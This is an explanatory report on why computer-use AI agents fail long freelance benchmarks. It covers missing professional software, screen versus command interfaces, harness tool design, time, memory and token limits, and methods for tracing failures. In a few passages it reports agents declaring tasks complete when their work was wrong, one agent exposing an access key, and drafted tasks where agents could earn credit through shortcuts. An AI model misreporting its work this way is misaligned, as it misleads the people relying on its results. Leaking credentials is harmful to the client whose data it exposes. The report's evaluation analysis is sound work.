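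A Windows machine with paid accounts for Photoshop and Fusion 360 would remove the first two obstacles. How much this would help depends on how often GIMP and FreeCAD cause failures. Testers could find out by having a professional do the same jobs in the agent's sandbox.

Agents' Last Exam comes closer to removing the first obstacle because it runs real software on both Windows and Linux, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes. Agents still fail more than half of it. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on version 1.1 of the exam, at 47.5%, according to the data company Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, which also lists results for other benchmarks. The exam only partly tests the use of graphical programs, which are the main tool in about a third of the public tasks.

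### The same tasks by screen and by command

GPT-5's two runs on the Remote Labor Index produced too few passes to show whether agents work better by operating software on screen or by issuing commands. Larger experiments have since compared the two methods on short tasks.

Li and colleagues reran OSWorld, a set of 369 everyday desktop tasks, with GPT-5.5. In one run, the model saw screenshots and used only a mouse and keyboard. In the other, it worked through commands and code without seeing the screen. Both runs used the same tasks and machines. The same automated judge inspected each machine for evidence that the agent had done what the user wanted, and people then reviewed its verdicts.

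The command-line agent passed 79.1% of the tasks and the screen agent 77.3%, a difference of six or seven tasks that could easily be chance. The command-line agent needed about half as many steps, averaging 14.3 against 29.0. Its largest advantage was in GIMP, where the percentages work out to 15 of 26 tasks passed, against 11 for the screen agent. The screen agent did better in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, passing 87.0% of tasks against 78.3%.

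*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences on 440 tasks in 18 programs. Its screen agents could only click, drag and type. Its command-line agents could change the work only through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each program. Both got the same instructions and starting files, and a script checked the result.

| Type of work | GPT-5.4 by screen | GPT-5.4 by command | GPT-5.5 by command |
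|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design (GIMP, Krita, draw.io) | 47.1% | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| CAD and 3D (FreeCAD, CloudCompare) | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Video (Shotcut, OBS) | 60.5% | 36.8% | 60.5% |
| Audio and music (Audacity, MuseScore) | 73.5% | 20.4% | 42.9% |
| Games (Godot) | 84.2% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Documents (LibreOffice Writer) | 51.3% | 5.1% | 64.1% |
| Presentations (LibreOffice Impress) | 78.1% | 9.4% | 46.9% |
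| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 24.3% | 48.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored 35 points lower when it worked through commands instead of the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points lower. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the smaller gap between their best screen agent, at 59.1%, and their best command-line agent, at 48.2%, but those two agents used different models.

Agents using commands did comparatively well in design, computer-aided design (CAD) and games. Zhou and colleagues point out that many visual tasks consist of setting exact properties, such as the position of a shape or the text of a label, which a command can do more directly than a mouse. In CAD, though, the better interface depended on the model. GPT-5.4 passed seven more of the 49 tasks with commands than through the screen, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each passed 11 fewer.

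Zhou and colleagues attributed 94% of a sample of 80 failed command-line runs by GPT-5.5 to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. After they used the scoring checks to find these faults and fixed them, the pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. This is a best case, because the repairs drew on knowledge of what the test would check. But it is still strong evidence that poor tool access can hide a good deal of ability, since the gain came from changing the tools and not the model.

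This also helps explain why commands did so much better on OSWorld. The agent could write any code there, so it could work around a missing command. In the 440-task test, the rules prohibited most workarounds. So even when a program is installed and connected, an agent may not be able to use all of it.

The screen agents had complete programs, but even the best one failed about 41% of the tasks. In 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4, the agent could not find the right menu or control in 39%, and in the other 61% it got the procedure wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation or doing steps out of order. In these runs the agent operated the software badly, and a licence for a better program would not fix that, because the agent would have to learn a new set of menus.

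### Why short tasks do not settle design, video and CAD projects

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while the median project on the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 11.5 hours. The short tasks also have a specified result, such as three renamed audio tracks, that a script can check. The earbuds client wanted an attractive animation, and many different files could have satisfied the brief.

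An agent that never looks at the screen can do well on the first kind of job, such as setting an object's position in FreeCAD to a fraction of a millimeter. But it has to judge from a picture whether the earbud's stem looks right, and then revise the model. Command-line access is probably enough to build the model but not to check how it looks.

WeaveBench's tasks are designed to require both a graphical interface and the command line. In one, the agent has to find a fault in a circuit design, correct the code, and mark the corrected signal in a graphical viewer. Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of the tasks with only the graphical interface, 3.5% with only the command line, and 35.1% with both.

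These numbers overstate the usual benefit of a second interface. Li and colleagues accepted a task only if it required both interfaces, which largely explains the collapse when agents had only one. The screen-only agents also ran out of room for their screenshots before finishing, which is a memory problem. On benchmarks that do not require both, the benefit is small. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added direct tool connections to OSWorld, and Li and colleagues cite a rise from 40.1% to 43.3%. The benefit for freelance multimedia projects is probably somewhere in between, since an agent can write much of an animation in code but has to watch the result.

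Li and colleagues also conclude that the most screen-dependent fields, 3D work and design, are the hardest for agents, but their results don't consistently support this. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% of design tasks and 33.3% of 3D tasks, but only 21.4% of web development tasks. None of these differences is reliable, because each field had just 10 to 18 tasks.

### How more tools can hurt

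Adding software does not always help, because an agent has to find the right tool and learn how to call it. Brand and Burnham made this criticism of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its harness offers separate tools for small operations such as editing a document's footer, and many of these tools only wrap Python libraries for Word and PowerPoint files. A model trained on a lot of code using those libraries must learn new commands for the same work. Brand and Burnham suspect that a plain coding harness such as Claude Code would do better.

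Brand and Burnham count 79 tools. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, count 63 across nine applications in *APEX-Agents*. Two of the 33 simulated workplaces also have financial data services, which add 187 more. The builders' figure of 63 is the better one for most tasks. The extra 16 tools in Brand and Burnham's count may manage the others or come from a different version of the software, but no explanation has been published.

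Vidgen and colleagues kept dozens of tool descriptions out of the model's limited memory by starting each agent with only a few tools, for planning and for finding other tools. The agent adds what it needs to a "toolbelt," but it has to spend steps managing its tools. Over 30,720 runs, agents made about 200,000 calls to add a tool and 78,000 to inspect one, which is about nine calls per run and roughly a fifth of all tool calls. Only running code was more common than adding a tool.

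It is less clear that this lowered the scores. When the same agent passed a task in one run and failed it in another, the successful run made about six fewer tool calls but used slightly more kinds of tool. Repeated attempts provide the best evidence that the tools were adequate. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, but passed 40.0% at least once in eight attempts, so it already had everything it needed for many of the tasks it usually failed. Nobody has published a run of APEX-Agents with most of the wrappers removed, so Brand and Burnham's criticism is plausible but untested. Vercel's success after cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two gives it some support.

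How a harness presents its tools can affect results even with the same software. Li and colleagues added the same screen controls to several harnesses. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of WeaveBench in Claude Code but 13.2% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex but 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model had the same desktop programs in both harnesses, so the programs can't explain the gaps. On Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, Claude Code was the weakest of four harnesses for Opus 4.7.

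### Current scores on longer computer work

*OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must prepare an expense claim from receipts spread across email, a bank account and an earlier report, and a new message changes the task halfway through. Others involve FreeCAD, the video editor Shotcut or the audio program REAPER. Each task has about 27 checks. All of them must pass for the task to count as fully completed, while the partial score gives credit for each check passed.

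In the first tests, in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld. Scores have risen quickly since. Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.3% full completion and a partial score of 77.7%. It also lists a second Opus 5 result at the same effort setting, with 31.4% and 68.3%, and doesn't explain the difference.

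Steel.dev's *osworld 2*, an independent collection of results, reports that the June and August releases of the benchmark have different tasks and grading. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion, from a run in which Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but on a subset that needs no internet access. Leading agents can now finish roughly a third or more of these tasks, but these scores can't safely be used to rank models that ran under different rules.

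In the June tests, the researchers found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of requirements and skipped final checks, so operating the programs was not the main difficulty. Creative programs were not unusually hard either. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 47.0% on the 30 tasks that involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models, compared with 49.5% overall. However, these scores mostly reflect checkable facts about the files, and an ugly animation could pass many of the checks.

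Task length mattered more. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Every model in that analysis scored zero on tasks longer than 163 minutes, and most freelance projects are longer still. Longer tasks also tend to be more complicated, so length alone may not explain the failures.

Anthropic lists newer models on both a later version of this benchmark and the Remote Labor Index.

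| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks (partial score) | Remote Labor Index (automation rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 20.8% |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 score about two points apart on computer use, but Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest computer-use score of the four models, yet its automation rate is slightly higher than Fable 5.1's. If operating software were the main limit on paid work, the two measures should agree more closely. The comparison is rough, because small differences between high partial scores can correspond to larger differences in full completion, and four models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, it suggests that Fable 5.2's large lead on freelance work comes mostly from something other than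 skill at operating software.

### Direct connections to professional programs

A direct connection lets an agent call a program's functions without clicking through its windows. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to software. With a good connection to Fusion 360, an agent could create a part, set its dimensions and export it without searching menus. That would remove the navigation errors that caused 39% of GPT-5.4's failures when it worked through the screen in the sample from Zhou and colleagues. But it could also introduce the main weakness of their command-line agents, because an agent can call only the functions that the connection's developer included.

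The ready-made commands for GIMP and FreeCAD are a reasonable stand-in for such connections. With them, GPT-5.5 passed 54.9% of the visual design tasks and 67.3% of the CAD and 3D tasks. The same model later scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where the sandbox also had GIMP and FreeCAD. Since the programs overlap, most of the difference must come from the length of the projects and the standard of judging.

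Progress on narrow CAD tests does not carry over easily to freelance projects either. On BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, OpenAI reports scores of 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 67.5% for Claude Fable 5, though the test was modified somewhat for the Claude models. Fable 5.1 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5 on BenchCAD, but only two points higher on the Remote Labor Index. CAD is only one part of that index, so a large gain in CAD could be hard to see in the total score.

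These tests check files, settings and dimensions. They do not measure whether a client would accept the work. The Remote Labor Index does, but none of the in-house setups its testers have described includes Photoshop or Fusion 360. It is therefore unknown how many more projects agents would complete with those programs.

The lack of professional software can't account for all of the failures. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same installed software, and Fable 5 passed 18 more projects. GIMP, FreeCAD and the other free programs must therefore have been good enough for at least 18 of the projects that Opus 4.8 failed. The cause is less clear for projects that no agent has passed. The free programs may be inadequate, or the models may not be good enough to use professional software.

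A useful experiment would rerun the CAD and image-editing projects that Fable 5.2 failed, once with the free programs and once with licensed copies of Photoshop and Fusion 360. Both runs would need the same budget and harness, and the usual judges. The free-software run is necessary because some projects would pass on a second attempt anyway. If many more projects passed with the licensed programs, clients could get much of the benefit by paying for another software subscription. If about the same number passed in both runs, buying better programs would do little until the models improved.

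## Do time, budget and sandbox limits hide what agents can do?

An agent with all the right programs can still run out of time, memory or money before it finishes. Every test sets such limits, and if one is too tight, the agent fails at work it could have done. Testers can measure how often this happens by loosening a limit and running the same agent again. In the published experiments, the results range from no measurable gain to an increase in the pass rate from 2% to 52%.

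### How a limit spoils a deliverable

A design project can easily run out of time during rendering. Five ten-second clips of the earbuds, at 30 frames per second, come to 1,500 frames. If a machine without a graphics processor needs 20 seconds per frame, rendering them takes more than eight hours. The 3D scene may be good, but if the session ends after four hours, the client gets only two clips and part of a third.

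A memory limit stops work more abruptly, because the system kills a program or the whole sandbox for exceeding it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistics task that some models begin by installing standard data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the sandbox runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory.

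If a download is blocked, the agent may waste much of the session looking for another way to get the program or font it needs. A turn limit caps the number of times the harness can call the model. Checking usually comes last, so it is the step most likely to be lost when the turns run out. The agent may then hand over a file without opening it and miss a fault such as a stem detached from its bud.

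Some of these failures are hard to recognize because agents adapt to the limit. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a test of data analysis, one harness stopped any step that took longer than a minute. A minute was too short to train some statistical models on large tables, so agents used simpler ones. Similarly, an agent might lower the render quality to finish within an hour. The judges would then see five complete but grainy clips and record poor quality, although the time limit was the cause.

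### Limits that clients would also set

Clients set prices and deadlines, so some limits on spending and time are realistic. But a client who hires someone for 11.5 hours of work, the median on the Remote Labor Index, expects to wait longer than an hour. The one-hour session in the first tests was therefore unrealistic, and so is the 60-minute limit that *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets on tasks from 35 occupations. Clients also don't limit the number of turns, and extra memory costs little compared with a freelancer's fee.

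Company security rules limit what agents can do. *Permission Denied* (2026) compares coding agents on ordinary computers and on computers with strict security settings, using 82 tasks that could still be solved under the strict settings. Success fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under those settings. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts, and successful runs took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens. Giving agents more time might therefore recover some of the loss without weakening security.

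Some companies can't send their design files to an outside AI provider, so their engineers have to run a smaller model on their own hardware. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) tested agents for these engineers in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*. When the task was to build a power converter simulation, a successful run took a median of 121 minutes on the local machine and 23 minutes with cloud models.

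Testers also restrict the network on purpose. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents could use the internet freely except for sites that held the test's answers, because downloading the answers doesn't demonstrate ability. Network limits also protect other people's systems and the client's data, such as the access key that an agent exposed in *OSWorld 2.0*. These limits aren't faults in the test, even though removing them might raise a score. To keep a test both safe and fair, testers can install the necessary programs and files in advance.

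### What happened when testers loosened the limits

Anthropic ran the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different memory and processing allowances, using the same Claude model and harness each time. In the strictest setup, the system killed a sandbox as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amounts. With no cap, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than in the strictest setup, a difference of about five tasks.

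Preventing crashes explains only part of that gain. Tripling the allowance cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success rates changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4 points. Without a cap, agents could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages and running heavy test programs.

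Memory mattered less for software repair. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used, so one run per problem could not have detected such a small effect. Rendering and 3D modeling probably need more memory than software repair, so the effect on freelance projects could be larger, but nobody has published a measurement.

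Tight limits can also make a task look impossible. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had not allowed enough resources for a valid solution to finish. Other repairs fixed outdated downloads and instructions that did not match the scoring. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new allowances and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

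The largest effect comes from the power-converter tasks. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, a local model called Flash-Next passed one of 48 attempts. In 26 of them, it used up its tokens before writing anything and submitted the blank template it had started with. When Li and colleagues doubled the cap, it passed 32 of 62. But a stronger cloud model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed all 12 of its attempts under the smaller cap and never used more than half of it. Because the cap seriously limited Flash-Next but didn't affect GPT-6.1 Sol, it is hard to blame the cap alone for Flash-Next's failures.

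The harness also affects how well an agent uses its budget. A model has no count of the tokens it has used unless the harness provides one. When the researchers added a running count to every tool result, two of 16 runs hit the larger cap, compared with 10 of 24 without it. The pass rate did not change significantly, but the energy used per solved task fell by about 40%.

Agents can still run out of tokens when they can see how many remain. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* had to write a cheap program that could label millions of texts or product listings, and they could check their remaining tokens at any time. The harness still stopped 21 of 60 runs at the cap, eight of them before they had delivered the required file. The researchers then repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the cap. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing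 and 1 is perfect. But with the new results included, 47 of the 60 runs still fell short of what the same model achieved by labeling texts directly, compared with 48 before. The cap had badly hurt a few runs but was not the main problem for most.

Some agents stopped far too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of entries, read the first 49 and ignored a notice that there were more. It submitted 49 answers with about 99% of its tokens unused.

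### How many failures end at a limit?

The number of failed runs that end at a limit is an upper bound on how many failures the limit could have caused. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. Each run was limited to five hours and, depending on the task, 100 to 300 turns. Of 1,506 failed runs, 706 ended at the turn limit and 37 at the time limit. In another 712, the agent declared the task complete when its work was incorrect.

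| Model | Score (of 100) | Runs stopped by a turn or time limit | Score if all of those had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 41 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 24 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 133 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 165 | 79.8 |

The last column is an upper bound, and it is implausibly high for the two weaker models. Failed runs generally used 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful ones, so many of the agents that reached the turn limit were probably stuck. One agent imported a drawing at the wrong scale and then kept trying to analyze the distorted part until its 300 turns ran out. For the two strongest models, even the upper bound leaves about half of the tasks unfinished, because they ended most of their failed runs themselves.

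Giving every agent the same turn limit favors those that use commands over those that work through the screen, because a script can do in one turn what takes dozens of clicks. Screen-based agents ran out of turns in 55% of their failures, compared with 36% for command-line agents.

Similarly, the time limit did not cause most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on *ClawBench* (2026), a set of everyday online tasks with a 30-minute limit. The model reached the limit without passing in 17% of its runs, but its typical failed run lasted nine minutes, compared with nearly 12 minutes for a typical successful one.

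### When more spending buys less

A larger budget helps little if the harness wastes it. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.95 per task in the harness Nanobot and $0.32 in OpenClaw. It earned full credit on 24.8% of the tasks in Nanobot and 31.0% in OpenClaw. Yao and colleagues put the true difference at between 1 and 11 percentage points, so OpenClaw was probably better as well as cheaper. Each fully completed task cost about $3.82 in Nanobot and $1.03 in OpenClaw.

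Nanobot called the model an average of 38.5 times per task, compared with 10.7 for OpenClaw. Much of the extra work may have been rereading. Nanobot shortens its record of earlier steps by removing tool results, and in some runs with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it removed results before the model had seen them. In one Nanobot run, the agent repeatedly read small pieces of the source code and did not start writing its repair until the 46th call.

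The same waste would make a spending cap more restrictive. If one harness needs three times as much money as another for the same progress, an agent with a $50 cap in the first gets only as far as it would with about $17 in the second. Raising the cap would help an agent like this, but fixing the harness would help more and cost less.

### Reading a curve of success against budget

Testers can find out whether a limit held an agent back by running the same agent with several budgets and plotting its pass rate against the budget. A single score isn't enough to tell. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a larger budget would probably bring more passes. If it is flat, the remaining failures come from the model, the harness or the tools.

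*Claw-Eval* (2026) gives a small example with two models on 161 tasks. Its budget is the reasoning setting, which affects how much text the model generates as it works.

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 32.3% |
| Medium | 61.5% | 34.2% |
| High | 60.2% | 55.9% |

GPT-5.4's curve is nearly flat, so more reasoning would probably not help it on these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve looks flat from low to medium reasoning, then rises by almost 22 points at high. A tester who stopped at medium would have wrongly concluded that more reasoning doesn't help Gemini. The steps between settings were also unequal. Gemini produced only 21% more text at medium than at low, but more than twice as much at high as at medium. Curves are easier to read when the budget doubles at each step.

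An agent can often hit its limit without the limit being the reason it fails. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget led to almost no additional successes. *AgenticDataBench* also reports no significant gain from rerunning tasks that had hit a limit, although its sample was small. Longer sessions mostly prolonged loops in which the agent made no progress.

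Comparing finished runs by cost doesn't show how a larger budget affects success. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding runs that used more tokens were no more successful, but this may be because harder tasks use more tokens. To separate the effect of budget from that of difficulty, testers have to run the same tasks with different budgets.

A rising curve does not show why the agent needs such a large budget. Flash-Next's curve was very steep, but GPT-6.1 Sol did the same kind of work with a fraction of the tokens. A larger budget may still be the practical choice for a client if the extra cost stays well below the price of the job.

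Nobody has published such a curve for the Remote Labor Index. The strongest agents are probably on a fairly flat part of it, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped by themselves in most of their failed runs on engineering tasks. The same happens on short desktop jobs. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) examined 11 OSWorld tasks that an agent failed every time, and in 27 of 33 runs the agent stopped by itself with a wrong result.

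But freelance projects are much longer, which could make the curve steeper. On two of the very long software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents often had a partly working program when time ran out. The critic used in the July 2026 tests also makes agents more likely to reach the cap, because it keeps them working after they would have stopped. The Center for AI Safety could check this by rerunning only the projects that ended at the cap, once with double the budget and once with the original budget as a control.

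## How can a single failure be traced to its cause?

The failure categories in the Remote Labor Index come from judges' written comments, which are good evidence of what is wrong with a deliverable but not of why it failed. In the first tests, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next, in 14.8%.

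These figures add up to 113.7% because a deliverable could have more than one fault. The true overlap is probably larger because judges had instructions to stop and fail a project once they found a flaw that made it unusable. A judge who couldn't open a video, for example, would not have gone on to criticize its lettering.

Each category also covers many different mistakes. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that explains agents' failures and groups those with similar causes. They applied it to 961 failures that they had sorted into eight conventional categories. The system split the 264 failures in the "incomplete" category into 163 groups. Some agents planned an action and never carried it out, some kept researching until the run ended, and some did the work but never saved the file. These mistakes need different fixes, though the exact number of groups means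 little because it depends on how similar two failures have to be to be grouped together.

### An eight-second video for an eight-minute brief

One agent in the first tests delivered a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues don't name the agent or the tool it used. Veo 3, the video generator in OpenHands, made clips of up to eight seconds, so the agent may have generated one clip and submitted it.

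The agent could have generated 60 clips and joined them, so Veo's limit would not fully explain the failure. Free command-line programs can join clips, and the OpenHands prompt included an instruction to install any software the agents' tools required. But 60 clips would have fit within the $30 spending limit only if each cost 50 cents or less. At two minutes per clip, generating them one after another would also have taken two hours. The agent might have had to make most of the video another way, for example from still pictures and narration.

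Even if the agent could not make a full-length video, it could have noticed that this one was too short. A simple command can read a video's length, so the check requires no visual judgment. The agent may have skipped the check, or known the length and submitted the clip anyway. It may also have misread minutes as seconds, in which case Veo's limit was irrelevant.

Testers could narrow down the cause with a series of tests.

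| Test | What it could show about the video |
|---|---|
| Read the log | Whether the agent requested one clip, tried to join several, or checked the length |
| Confirm that the job is possible in the sandbox | Whether any permitted method gives an eight-minute video within the limits |
| Have a professional try it with the agent's software | Whether a skilled person could make an acceptable video there |
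| Remove one obstacle and rerun | Whether a larger budget, for example, is enough |
| Swap the harness | Whether the same model finishes with different prompts and tools |
| Swap the model | Whether another model finishes with the same equipment |
| Repeat each run | How much the result varies by chance |

### Reading the log

The best place to start is the log of the agent's actions and their results, where it is easy to check facts such as whether the agent ever opened its video. Deciding which action caused the failure is much harder.

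Since *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), researchers have tried to trace failures automatically, a task they call automated failure attribution. An AI model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the earliest step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. Researchers then compare its answers with labels people assigned.

Current models often misidentify the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models named the right step 43% to 52% of the time on short logs, which averaged nine steps, and 25% to 39% of the time on longer ones, which averaged 29. They named the right agent more often, 57% to 67% of the time on short logs and 57% to 82% on long ones. The study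 used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little. Logs of freelance projects can run to hundreds of steps, which probably makes the task harder.

One reason for the errors is that the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In their example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. A reader looking for the most obvious trouble will blame one of the failed recoveries. The researchers' method treats the earlier steps that a bad step relied on as possible causes. With the better of two models, it found the right step in 23% to 62% of cases, depending on the test set.

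An error in the log may also have had no effect on the outcome. Yao and colleagues examined logs from Harness-Bench and found that agents had fully recovered from about 90% of the tool errors in their main sample. Of 1,400 runs that earned full credit, 403 contained an error of some kind. The researchers had too little evidence to classify 1,467 of the 6,864 logs they studied.

A convincing explanation of a failure may apply only to the run it came from. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations by building new tasks in which the same mistake could occur. For example, if an agent had analyzed a spreadsheet but failed to save its report, the new task might involve a database and a different file format. About 40% of the mistakes never recurred, and only 17% recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks. The others recurred less often or had too few tests to judge. A mistake that doesn't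 recur may still have caused the original failure, but fixing it will probably do little for other projects.

### Could anyone have done the job there?

An agent should not be blamed for failing an impossible task. The usual safeguard is to run a reference solution, or worked answer, in the sandbox and confirm that it passes. Yao and colleagues did this for all 300 of their tasks.

Running a reference solution doesn't reveal every fault in a test. Huang and colleagues had an AI system draft new tasks, then checked that the reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. Of 1,451 drafts, 349 failed this check. An AI reviewer then rejected another 638, many because an agent could get credit through a shortcut or because the scoring included a requirement missing from the instructions. Machine-written drafts are probably much rougher than real commissions, so these rates are weak evidence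 about the Remote Labor Index.

A reference solution shows that a solution exists, but not that anyone could find it in the time allowed, because its writer already knew the answer. The professionals' deliverables in the Remote Labor Index prove even less about the sandbox, because freelancers made nearly all of them outside it.

A better test would give professionals the agent's brief, software and limits, and send their work to the usual judges. Mazeika and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show how many projects a skilled person could have completed with the agent's setup. Repeating 20 average projects at the original prices would cost about $12,700, plus the cost of judging.

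If most of the professionals passed, inadequate software probably wouldn't explain the agents' failures on those projects. That result could still be misleading about command-line agents, because the professionals would be able to see the screen as they worked. If most of the professionals failed, the software might be inadequate, or they might be unfamiliar with it. They would need time to practice, since an experienced Photoshop user could do poor work in GIMP on the first day.

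### Removing one obstacle at a time

Rerunning the agent with one thing changed gives stronger evidence than reading the log, because it shows whether the change affects the result. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with 62 failures by smaller models in a simulated online store's back office. Thirteen other models each read the logs and proposed one corrected action. Five times for each correction, the researchers restored the store to its exact state before the original action, substituted the corrected one, and let the original agent continue.

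The control runs restored the same state and repeated the agent's original action. With corrections from Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, the agents succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with about 4.5% in the control runs. At randomly chosen steps, repeating the original action led to success 27.7% of the time. A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked unless the tester also reruns the agent without the fix. For five of the failures, no model's correction led to success.

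A few reruns can still mislead. Suppose an agent fails all five attempts with the original budget and passes three of five with a larger one. If the budget made no difference, all three passes would fall among the larger-budget attempts about one time in 12.

More than one correction can fix the same failed run. One of the 62 failures involved a customer who was owed compensation for late deliveries. Nine models corrected the agent's email to the customer, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Two other models corrected a step nine steps earlier by having the agent look up an order, and it succeeded in three of five. At both steps, repeating the original action worked at most once in five attempts. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a working repair may not correct the original cause. *DoVer* (2025), which also tests explanations by editing a step and rerunning, reports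 that many failures have more than one workable repair.

A fix can also help by giving the agent a hint. If testers gave the video agent a tool labeled "join clips," it might succeed because it learned from the label what to do, even if it could already join clips without the tool. Canale and Soulis reduced this problem by removing explanatory text from the corrected actions.

Testing a repair by running it requires restoring the earlier state exactly, which is hard when a project uses live websites or a video generator that gives a different result each time. *CausalFlow* (2026) ran its repairs on programming and mathematics tasks, but for web browsing it had a model predict whether the repair would work. That prediction is also a judgment based on the log, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the original diagnosis.

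### Swapping the harness or the model

If a model fails a task in one harness and repeatedly succeeds at it in another, something about the first harness probably contributed to the failure, but the comparison does not identify what. Yao and colleagues examined pairs of runs on the same task in which Qwen3.8-27B scored zero in Goose and at least 0.80 in OpenCode.

In one pair of runs, Qwen had to complete a recovery job involving calibration certificates, once in Goose and once in OpenCode. In Goose, it tried to read a file with an image tool and an incomplete filename. While reasoning, it recognized both mistakes, but it repeated them in its next calls. The run had 17 tool errors. Qwen did read the right file and search the database, but it never wrote the required plan, and six other files were missing. In OpenCode, the agent read the file on its third request to the model, wrote the plan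 by the eighth, and scored 0.92.

Qwen got past Goose's lack of a tool for reading text files but still did not finish. A better file reader might therefore have prevented the errors without producing the deliverables, although the missing tool is a reasonable explanation from the log alone. Luck may have contributed, because the researchers selected these single runs for Goose's bad results. Adding a file reader to Goose and repeating the runs would test the effect of the missing tool more directly.

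The result of a swap may not apply to other models or tasks. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect application documents from six people, it earned full credit in Goose but scored zero in Hermes, where it overlooked one person's declaration and sent that person an unnecessary reminder.

If a different model completes the task with the same equipment, that equipment is good enough for at least one model. It may still have faults that a stronger model can work around, as other models did with the missing file reader in Goose. If the second model fails too, the equipment may be to blame, or both models may lack the same skill.

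Harness effects are easy to miss without running the same model in another harness. Huang and colleagues classified 940 failures and attributed only 3.1% to the harness and 1.9% to formatting, counting the other 95.0% as real failures to do the task. A classification like this mainly catches visible faults, so it may understate the harness's effect. Qwen's missing plan would probably count as a failure to do the task, even though the same model wrote the plan in OpenCode.

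### Why the blame need not add up to 100%

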